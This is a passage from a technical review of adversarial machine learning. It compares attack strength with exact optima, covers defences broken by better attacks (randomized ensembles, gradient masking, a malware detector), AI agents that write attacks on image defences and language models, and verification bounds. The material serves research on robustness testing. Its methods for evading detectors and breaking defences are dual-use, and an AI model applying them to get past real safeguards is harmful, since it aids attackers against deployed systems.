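*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) applies quantal response to a general-sum game in which the defender places decoys on a network and the attacker picks a target. The standard Stackelberg solution assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Rahman and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, a quantal attacker instead splits evenly between tied targets, so the defender gets the average of its payoffs from those targets rather than the highest.

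The standard solution tends to create ties between targets. In one 16-node game, it left five targets tied and predicted a defender payoff of −76.92, but the defender got about −77.4 against quantal attackers. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same network's vulnerabilities with an older system, nine targets were tied, and the defender got around −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

An attacker who makes mistakes can do more damage than a perfect one, even if the defender plans for those mistakes. On an 8-node network, the best payoff the defender could get was −48.94 against a perfect attacker who broke ties in the defender's favour, but −51.19 against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.5.

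Rahman and colleagues also tested what happens if the defender assumes the wrong λ. In four games, each with 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, the quantal strategy always beat the standard one. In the first 16-node game, however, the average gain was only 0.19, compared with a loss of about 77. The gains of 46% to 175% in the paper's abstract come from separate tests with differently scaled payoffs.

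In a further test, one fixed quantal strategy beat the standard strategy against 12 of 18 kinds of attacker and roughly tied with it against two. It did worse than the standard strategy, by 0.12 to 0.24, against the other four, which put all or much of their probability on a single best response.

Quantal response is a poor model of a gradient attack's errors because it always makes the best action the most likely. On detector A, a quantal attacker with λ = 1 choosing between uploads of 2 and 8 would choose 8 about 97% of the time, but PGD with small steps from x = 1 never reaches 8.

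### Solver error and payoff error

Some analysts look for a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game instead of a Stackelberg one. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, consider games in which the payoffs come from simulating a network under each pair of attacker and defender policies. They define exploitability as the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching policy, and bound each player's gain by

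solver error + max_i (true − estimated payoff of policy i) + (estimated − true payoff of the current mixture).

All payoffs are measured against the opponent's computed mixture. The solver error is the gain still available in the estimated game, and the analyst can calculate it. The other two terms come from errors in the estimated payoffs. The proof doesn't require a zero-sum game.

A payoff error can make the analyst miss a profitable switch only if it understates an alternative or overstates the attacker's current mixture. Suppose the current mixture is worth 3 and the analyst estimates an alternative at 2.9. If the alternative is really worth 4, the attacker can gain 1 by switching. If it is really worth 2, the estimate is wrong by almost as much, but the attacker has nothing to gain.

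An older bound uses twice the largest payoff error in the game, even if that error affects only policies that the opponent never plays. In 240 test runs on games with known payoffs, the older bound exceeded the true exploitability by a median factor of 11.4, compared with 2.3 for the new bound. If the new bound had left out the solver error, it would have fallen below the true exploitability in three of the runs.

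Calculating this bound requires the true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues also give a version that an analyst can compute from simulations alone, but it is much looser. In two of their test games, with four simulations per measured payoff, this version averaged about 0.94 on a payoff scale of 0 to 1, while the true exploitability averaged 0.017 in one game and 0.038 in the other. They calculate that guaranteeing a bound of 0.05 would take 32,640 simulations, about 18 times as many as are needed to simulate every pair of policies four times.

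These bounds cover only policies on the analyst's list, so they do not include the attack gap. If the best attack is missing from the list, the attacker's true possible gain is higher by the difference in payoff between that attack and the best one listed. The analyst would need to add a bound on this difference.

Low exploitability does not guarantee a low loss for the defender either. If C is the company's only detector, both thefts are 0.1-equilibria because the intruder can gain at most 0.1 by switching, but the company loses 1 from one theft and 9 from the other.

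### Whether to plan for a perfect attacker

If real attackers rarely find their best response, planning for one who always does may waste resources. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) make this argument about phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. They say real attackers weigh costs against benefits, so the worst case is the exception. Phishing is meant to be cheap, and most attempts fail. Even a site that gets past the detector still has to fool its visitors, so an attacker has little reason to spend much on evasion. Defences can also raise false positives, and even a 1% increase can be a serious problem.

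Apruzzese and colleagues tested 18 phishing detectors against 12 attacks. The realistic, low-effort attacks reduced detection performance by 3–10%, much less than the attacks in many earlier papers. The researchers describe some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks because the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but that result does not rule out a small effect.

The opposing argument is that a guarantee against one attack algorithm no longer holds when someone uses a better one. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves note that researchers have broken promising defences within a few months. On detector A, a few random restarts will usually find the better peak, so the attacker doesn't need a new algorithm. Once one attacker has found it, others can copy the upload size, so most never have to search.

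The two sides are partly talking about different limits. An attacker who will not spend more than $15 has fewer actions available, and the analyst can include that limit in the allowed set or subtract costs from the payoff. Investigators can check such a limit against prices and past attacks. Their estimate may still be wrong, as Galloway and colleagues found when they evaded domain-reputation systems for about $15. An attacker who uses PGD has the same actions available as one with a better algorithm, but has failed to find the best one. The analyst has much less reason to expect that limit to last.

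A defender who is unsure how well attackers search can compare the average damage under each detector. Suppose a share q of attackers finds the upload of 8 on detector A and the rest stop at 2. The average damage is 2 + 3.6q with A and 3 with B, so B is better if q is above about 28%. Even a search from a single random start finds the larger upload 60% of the time. To justify choosing A, the defender would need evidence that most attackers search less well than that and will keep doing so while the detector is in use.

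## How far iterative attacks fall short in practice

To measure an attack gap, an analyst needs the attacker's true maximum, which exact solvers can compute only for small networks. For larger networks, analysts usually compare an old attack with a new one that does better. The difference between their results is a lower bound on the old attack's gap.

### Comparisons with exact optima

Early comparisons of attacks with exact solutions were very small. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack this way on 90 images of handwritten digits, using a network with about 20,000 parameters. In 2019, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues published MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest change that alters a network's classification. Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify for a much larger comparison and released the results as a dataset, UG100.

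Marro and Lombardi trained 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, half to classify digits and half to classify CIFAR10 images. They used ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and a variant of PGD training that also pruned the network. They then attacked about 2,250 images per dataset with seven methods, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and random noise. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any of the seven found, measured by the largest change to a single pixel value.

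| Result | Digits | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the smallest possible change | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Images with an excess below 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Average excess with faster attack settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |

The faster attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer and were nearly as accurate. The main experiment, including the exact solutions, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

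These figures measure distance, not the attacker's payoff. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 0.1, and the attacks overestimate every distance by 4.09%. The attacks then miss only the images whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1, or about 2% of images if the true distances were spread evenly from 0 to 0.2.

The true average excess may be somewhat larger, because Marro and Lombardi left out the cases where MIPVerify could not prove that it had found the optimum. These cases, about 12% for digits and 16% for CIFAR10, may be harder for the attacks too. The networks were also weak by current standards. With ordinary training, the CIFAR10 networks classified only 48–56% of unaltered images correctly. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results may not hold for other defended networks.

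For larger networks, Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the restart experiment described earlier that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. UG100 supports this conjecture for small networks, including those trained against PGD. But agreement among restarts shows only that the runs reach similar values of the loss they maximise. If that loss is a poor substitute for the attacker's payoff, every run can fail in the same way.

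### A randomised ensemble that looked robust

This happened with a defence from game theory. In 2020, Rafael Pinot and colleagues argued that for any deterministic classifier, a more robust randomised one exists. They trained one network against PGD and a second on attacks aimed at the first, then picked one of the two at random for each image, with about a 90% chance of picking the first.

They tested the pair with adaptive PGD, which follows the gradient of the average loss over the two networks. With only two networks, the attacker can compute this average exactly, so the randomness adds no noise to the gradient. On CIFAR10, the pair seemed about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that most or all of this advantage came from a flaw in the attack.

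An example with two linear classifiers is enough to show the flaw. Suppose the defender uses each classifier with probability ½, and a classifier is correct when its score is positive. If the attacker changes an event's two features by a and b, the scores become 0.8 − a and 0.8 − b. The attacker must keep the length of the change, √(a² + b²), at or below 1.

| Change (a, b) | Scores | Average cross-entropy | Chance of an error |
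|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.371 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −0.2 and 0.8 | 0.585 | 50% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.648 | 0 |

The attacker can fool one classifier by putting the whole allowed change into one feature. Fooling both would require a change longer than 1.13, so the best possible payoff is a 50% chance of an error. But the average cross-entropy is highest when the attacker splits the change equally, which fools neither classifier. Adaptive PGD goes straight to this global maximum of its loss, which leaves an attack gap of 0.5.

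For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the classifiers' weights. Each step therefore attacks a blend of the classifiers, which the defender may never use. Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it finds a harmful change whenever one exists and every classifier is right on the original input. They prove that adaptive PGD is inconsistent.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary and adds a large enough push in that direction to fool the classifier, if the limit allows. It keeps the change unless the ensemble's average accuracy rises. In the example, ARC fools one classifier and gets the full 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for two-class linear classifiers. For neural networks, ARC repeats the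 procedure with linear approximations, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The table shows accuracy under attack when the attacker may change every pixel slightly. Each ensemble contains two networks of the same design.

| Network and dataset | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
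| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

With ResNet-20, the attack gap of adaptive PGD was at least 20.39 percentage points, enough to change which defence looked better. Under adaptive PGD, the ensemble looked 15 points better than the single network, but under ARC it was 5 points worse. The same reversal occurred with all five network designs and all four datasets in the paper.

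With ten random restarts, adaptive PGD left the ResNet-20 ensemble 62.95% accurate, slightly more than without them, so relying on restarts would have been falsely reassuring. The restarts found changes that had a higher average loss but caused fewer errors, as the equal split does in the linear example.

Adaptive PGD fell even further short against an ensemble of three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes attacks on one network unlikely to work on the others. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

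Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out when it helps to mix two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can make each classifier err. Let p be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. Mixing beats the better classifier only if

p > |η₁ − η₂|,

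and the best mixture is then 50–50.

In Pinot and colleagues' design, the attacker can always fool the second network, so η₂ = 1. If η₁ is 54%, as the ResNet-20 result suggests, p would have to exceed 46%. This would mean that on about 84% of the inputs where the first network is vulnerable, no change that fools it could also fool the second. That is unlikely, because attacks often transfer between networks. The theorem also rules out the 90–10 mixture as a unique optimum, which the mixture had appeared to be under adaptive PGD.

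Randomising can still be worthwhile. Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theory to design a training method, BARRE, and report that its randomised ensembles are as robust as larger adversarially trained networks and as conventional ensembles, while needing much less computation.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Adaptive PGD had an accurate gradient of the wrong objective. Other defences use gradient masking, which makes the gradient itself uninformative by flattening it, adding randomness or including a step with no useful derivative. Masking can stop a gradient attack even when inputs that would fool the detector are as common as before.

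*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression, random noise and other ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see on shopping pages. On 60 pages, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% (five pages) when the attacker did. With random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The sample is small, but for each defence the 95% intervals with and without the attacker's knowledge do not overlap.

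The informed attacker used a standard technique against each defence. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so the attacker ran the real compression to score an image but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Against random noise, the attacker averaged the gradient over several draws. A Stackelberg analysis assumes that the attacker knows the defence, so the 40.0% figure comes from a poor approximate best response.

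Gradient masking has misled many researchers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and name gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness. Even attacks designed for a particular defence can be too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which their designers had already tested with such attacks.

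Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack the same year to make testing less dependent on the tester's choices. It combines three gradient-based attacks, which need little tuning, with a random search that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is still a common baseline in 2026, but no fixed set of attacks works against every defence, so researchers also write attacks for each defence they test.

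### An unstable gradient

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack still matters. The researchers trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and gets a reward if the guess is right. Half of the guesses during training were random. On CIFAR10, PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 5%, but left a reinforcement-trained network of the same design 56% accurate.

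Most of this advantage disappeared under other attacks. In a separate test, PGD run directly on the reinforcement-trained network left it 48.84% accurate, while PGD examples made on the ordinary network left the reinforcement-trained one only 8.29% accurate. The direct attack therefore fell short of the best response by at least 40 percentage points, even though it had full access to the network's weights.

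Zou and colleagues traced the problem to the gradient. On the ordinary network, successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one. Its gradients were also much smaller, but this version of PGD takes steps of a fixed length, so the changing direction probably did more to stop the attack than the small gradients.

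AutoAttack also removed most of the difference in accuracy between the two networks. Under its first component, the reinforcement-trained network was 16.71% accurate and the ordinary one 15.42%. The ordinary network did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the two attacks seem to have had different limits on how much they could change the input. The useful comparison is therefore between networks under the same attack.

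Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave more lasting protection. Under the same component of AutoAttack, the combined network was 36.27% accurate, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. But direct PGD overstated the combined network's robustness, leaving it 46.91% accurate, while examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 22.56%.

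Transferred attacks can threaten deployed systems too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware classifier depends in part on a single neural network that is vulnerable to them. An attacker needs to change only a few bytes of a file.

Some defences deliberately mislead the attacker's search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) considers attackers who can submit inputs and see only the classifier's scores. The defence adds a consistent bias to the objective these attackers optimise, which they cannot average away as they could random noise. It did better than two rival defences against the more successful of two adaptive attacks. This result is useful evidence about attackers who rely on the scores, but an attacker who transfers examples from another network can avoid the bias.

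### Five estimates for one malware detector

For malware, an attack's settings and rounding rule can matter as much as the choice of attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi re-evaluated eight neural detectors for Android apps. The strongest, PAD-SMA, combines a malware detector with a second network that looks for disguised apps, and trains both against attacks. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 gradient attacks succeeded against it more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changed features.

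| Attack on PAD-SMA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier evaluation, 15 gradient attacks | below 16.55% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, better of the two usual rounding rules | 8.25% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, new rounding rule | 36.82% |
| PGD, new rounding rule | 79.90% |
| σ-binary | 94.56% |

PGD is an old method, so much of the increase did not require a new kind of attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran up to 10,000 steps and tuned the settings for each detector. They say earlier studies often used few steps and the same settings throughout. They also used their own split of the data, which could explain some of the difference from the earlier evaluation.

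Their new attack, σ-binary, aims to change as few features as possible. The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ),

where δ_i is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. A large change counts as nearly 1 and a tiny one as nearly 0. The attack also sets the smallest changes to zero as it runs, and adjusts how far past the decision boundary it aims, so that rounding does less damage. It evaded PAD-SMA 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features and 89.79% of the time with up to 50.

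Like the earlier rounding tests, these attacks stayed in feature space, so the success rates may not carry over to working apps.

### Gradient responses that miss people who could cheat

Gradient attacks can also fail on simple, undefended classifiers. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) studies people who can alter their data to get a favourable decision, such as loan approval. A positive decision is worth 1 to a person and a negative one −1, so they will give up as much as 2 in utility to change a negative decision to a positive one.

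The classifier's verdict has no useful gradient, so the usual gradient response maximises its score minus the cost of the change. Suppose the classifier is linear with weights w, and moving a distance d costs d²/2. Everyone on the negative side within a distance of 2 from the boundary should cross it. The gradient response instead moves everyone by the same distance, ‖w‖, so if ‖w‖ is 1, people between 1 and 2 from the boundary don't reach it.

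If the defender multiplies the classifier's weights and constant by 3, every verdict stays the same, but the gradient response now moves people a distance of 3 at a cost of 4.5. That is more than a positive verdict is worth, so an analyst who discards irrational moves concludes that nobody can profitably cheat, even though the classifier is as vulnerable as before.

Geary and colleagues propose searching for the cheapest change that produces a positive verdict, using a multiplier method like the one described earlier for a limit on detection. They compared the share of data points for which each response could change the verdict at an acceptable cost. These are four of the nine results for neural networks:

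| Dataset | Gradient response | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 0.40% | 12.80% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 4.97% | 20.85% |
| mobile c36 | 0.00% | 28.75% |
| Employee | 17.29% | 15.57% |

Geary and colleagues discarded any response that failed or cost too much, so each percentage is a lower bound on the share of points that an exact best response could change. The multiplier method found more vulnerable points on eight of the nine datasets but slightly fewer on the Employee data, so it also misses some.

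The error also affected training. Geary and colleagues trained networks against each response, then tested them against both. On the bank data, accuracy was 67.55% after training against the gradient response, 80.75% after ordinary training, and 81.30% after training against the multiplier method. On six of the nine datasets, training against the gradient response did worse than ordinary training, which ignores strategic behaviour, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

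### Why the gap depends on the network

If many actions evade a detector, the attacker doesn't need to find the best one. A search that stops slightly short of the best point may still cross the decision boundary and get the full payoff. Every attack that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran on their undefended detector succeeded 100% of the time, except for Mimicry, which copies benign apps without using gradients.

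Defences remove many of the easy attacks, so the quality of the search matters more, but this alone doesn't necessarily create a large gap between the attacks found and the best ones available. UG100 included networks trained against PGD, and its average errors were still small. Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences, probably because it removes successful attacks without greatly disrupting the search for those that remain.

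The large gaps came from attacks that had no useful direction to follow. Adaptive PGD maximised a loss that did not match the number of errors, reinforcement learning made the gradient change direction from step to step, and JPEG compression blocked the gradient. More steps or restarts may not help then, and the attacker needs a different objective, a substitute gradient or another network to attack first.

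The way researchers develop defences also makes large gaps more likely. They adjust a defence until it resists the attacks they run, which can select for defences where those attacks miss adversarial examples that exist, as in the earlier example with 100 detectors. They are also more likely to publish a defence that resists the attacks. Few people adjust an ordinary network to defeat PGD, so there is less reason to expect PGD to fail on one.

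The exact comparisons are also biased, because solvers can handle only small networks, where the search is probably easiest. UG100 therefore gives little reason to expect a gap of 2–4% on a large network, even an undefended one.

### AI agents that write attacks

Until recently, an expert had to adapt an attack to each new defence. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can do this. Its main set contains 51 implementations of published image defences, and an easier set contains 24 that Google researchers rewrote as teaching exercises. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images to fool the defence. The attack counts as a success if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

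In the first tests, in March 2025, the agent that did best on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It worked in four stages, and the number of defences it could handle fell at each one:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

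Some failures had little to do with security. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures resembled human researchers' mistakes. When a defence had a misleading gradient, the agent followed it and never found a correct fix. In one case, the agent replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient unrelated to the defence.

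The results improved quickly. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the July version of their paper that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and that a group of agents together broke 37%. The group also broke 87% of the teaching exercises. AI models have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent repeatedly modify existing attacks on language models. The agent produced new attack algorithms that outperformed all the existing methods they tested.

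Cheap agents make it harder to justify modelling the attacker as a fixed algorithm such as PGD. In the March 2025 tests, attacks cost an average of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. An attacker with that budget can try an attack written for the detector in use, including one that replaces a misleading gradient.

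## Bounding and testing the attack gap

An attack shows that the attacker can get at least the payoff û that it finds. A verifier, which is software that proves statements about a network, can show that no allowed action pays more than some amount U. The true maximum W(c) lies between them,

û ≤ W(c) ≤ U,

so the attack gap is at most U − û. Both numbers must refer to the same set of allowed actions.

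Researchers who train image classifiers already report lower and upper bounds on accuracy against the best attacker. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed change causes an error. The upper bound is accuracy under AutoAttack.

A proved upper bound U for the final mixture is also an upper bound on V, the value of the game, because the attacker can achieve at least V against any detector or mixture. The multiplicative-weights method lacks such a bound on V.

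### Bounding detector A

On detector A, the inspection probability is linear between 0, 2, 4, 8 and 10. In each of these pieces, the payoff cannot exceed the largest upload times the largest chance of escape:

| Uploads | Largest upload | Largest chance of escape | Upper bound on payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 to 8 | 8 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 7 |

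The overall bound is 7. An upload of 8 gives the attacker 5.6, so the gap for an attack that finds this upload is at most 1.4. The bound is too high because it combines the largest upload in the last piece, which is 10, with the best chance of escape, which occurs at 8.

Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting only the pieces that could still beat 5.6, so the analyst drops the first three. Splitting the last piece at 9 gives bounds of 6.3 and 3.5, which lowers the overall bound to 6.3 and the possible gap to 0.7. Each further halving of the piece next to 8 halves the remaining gap. After eight splits, the bound is within 0.006 of the true maximum.

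An analyst whose attack had stopped at x = 2 would see a payoff of 2 and a bound of 6.3. The analyst can't tell from this gap alone whether the attack fell short or the bound is loose, but the piece with the highest bound is a good place to start another attack. PGD started anywhere between x = 8 and x = 9 climbs to x = 8.

### How a verifier bounds a larger network

With many features, the verifier cannot list every linear piece. It can still find the lowest inspection probability in a region exactly by mixed-integer programming. Suppose a ReLU unit has input z, which can range from l < 0 to u > 0, and output y. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on:

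y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The rest of a ReLU network is already linear. The payoff is nonlinear because it multiplies the reward by the chance of escape, but the analyst can group the actions into regions by reward. If no action in a region has a reward above r, proving that c(x) ≥ 1 − V/r throughout the region shows that none has a payoff above V. For uploads between 8 and 9, r = 9, so proving that c(x) ≥ 0.3 gives the bound of 6.3.

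The exact problem is NP-hard, so verifiers try cheaper bounds first. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. For uploads between 8 and 10, detector A's three units output 6 to 8, 4 to 6 and 0 to 2, so

c(x) ≥ 0.5 × 6 − 0.675 × 6 + 0.525 × 0 = −1.05.

This is useless, since a probability is never negative. The calculation combines the first unit's output at x = 8 with the second's at x = 10.

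Linear relaxation avoids some of this error by keeping track of x. ReLU(z) is never below z, and between l and u it is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Over the whole range from 0 to 10, that line for the second unit is 0.6x. Therefore

c(x) ≥ 0.5(x − 2) − 0.675(0.6x) + 0.525(x − 8) = 0.62x − 5.2,

which limits the payoff to about 8.39 without any splitting. Interval arithmetic gives only the trivial limit of 10. If the verifier then splits a region, or considers a unit's on and off states separately, fewer units remain uncertain and the lines fit more closely.

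### How far verification scales

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

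Almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers, so the overall percentage is flattering. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
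| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is a large network, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The malware problems were also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, solved 149 of the 150. Four tools solved all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solvable at moderate sizes.

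The SoundnessBench benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so an analyst who relies on PGD can miss them. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. On the vision transformers, ACT declared all 200 problems safe, many more than α,β-CROWN did. The designers had removed the problems on which PGD found a counterexample, so a false declaration would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten invalid answers on other benchmarks. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a bound that holds by a tiny margin may fail in use.

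Certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues give these results for α,β-CROWN, with 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
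| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

With changes of up to 2/255, the standard network's true accuracy against the best attacker is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. A defender who chose by certified accuracy alone might just pick the network that is easier to verify.

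According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best results at a limit of 8/255 come instead from methods that restrict how quickly a network's output can change.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a bound without analysing the network's units. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature before running the detector, so the probability of inspection becomes

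c̄(x) = average of c(x + noise).

However irregular c is, this average cannot change abruptly. If the attacker moves from x to x′, a straight-line distance d away, then

c̄(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(c̄(x)) − d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Suppose the smoothed detector inspects x with probability 0.95. If the attacker moves by σ, the chance of escape is at most 26%. If they move by 2σ, the limit rises to 64%.

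Smoothing fits the detection game well because a defender who draws the noise once and keeps it hidden inspects x with probability exactly c̄(x), so the smoothed detector is a mixed strategy. Its false-positive rate will usually differ from the original detector's, so the defender has to check it against the cap again.

The analyst can only estimate the average by sampling, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a classifier. It draws 100 noisy copies of an image to choose a class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower confidence limit, p, on that class's probability. If p is at least ½, no change smaller than

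σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier abstains. The confidence limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. That is the chance of an unlucky sample, not the chance that an attack succeeds, but among 10,000 certified images about ten certificates could be wrong.

With σ = 0.25, the certified distance is about 0.31 if 9,000 of the 10,000 copies agree and 0.80 if they all do. With 100,000 unanimous copies, it would rise only to 0.95. These distances are small for an image. A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 image, changes each by only about 1/255.

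Smoothing's main advantage is that it works with networks of any size, as long as the analyst has enough compute to run them thousands of times. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier and reports the best certified accuracy to date on three standard image datasets for perturbations limited in straight-line distance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same general approach to a large ImageNet classifier, but certifies only 250 test images.

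### When the bound covers the wrong attacks

Most certificates cover small changes to a given event, but an attacker may hide by making quite different changes. Suppose an intruder would like to upload 4, and the analyst certifies detector A for changes of up to 1. Between 3 and 5, the detector inspects with probability at least 0.5, so the intruder's payoff is at most 2.5. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't cover an upload of 8, which would give the intruder 5.6.

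Realistic obfuscation often makes large changes in feature space. Copying one piece of code from a benign app can add many features at once, and cover activity can multiply the number of queries in a user's history. The analyst could get a valid upper bound by certifying a region large enough to contain every realistic attack. But a region that large may also include events that look exactly like benign ones, in which case the bound is close to the full reward.

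The safeNLP benchmark tries to define a more realistic set of inputs. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that preserved its meaning, converted the results into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them. α,β-CROWN proved that 418 of the 1,080 boxes were safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence. Rewrites that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, so a proof that it is safe does not cover every way of rephrasing the sentence.

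### Planting an attack to see whether the search finds it

Without a useful upper bound, an analyst can at least test the attack on a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose such a test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It keeps all but the last layer of the defended network, so whatever made the original hard to attack should still be there:

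1. Take a test input and sample points around it, some well inside the allowed region and some on its edge.
2. Train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another.
3. If it separates them perfectly, run the original attack on the new network, starting from the test input. Each edge point is a successful attack that the search could find.
4. Repeat for many inputs, and compare the success rate with that of random guessing.

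Defences that include a separate detector need two versions of the test, one in which the planted points must escape the detector and one in which they must trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should fail the other.

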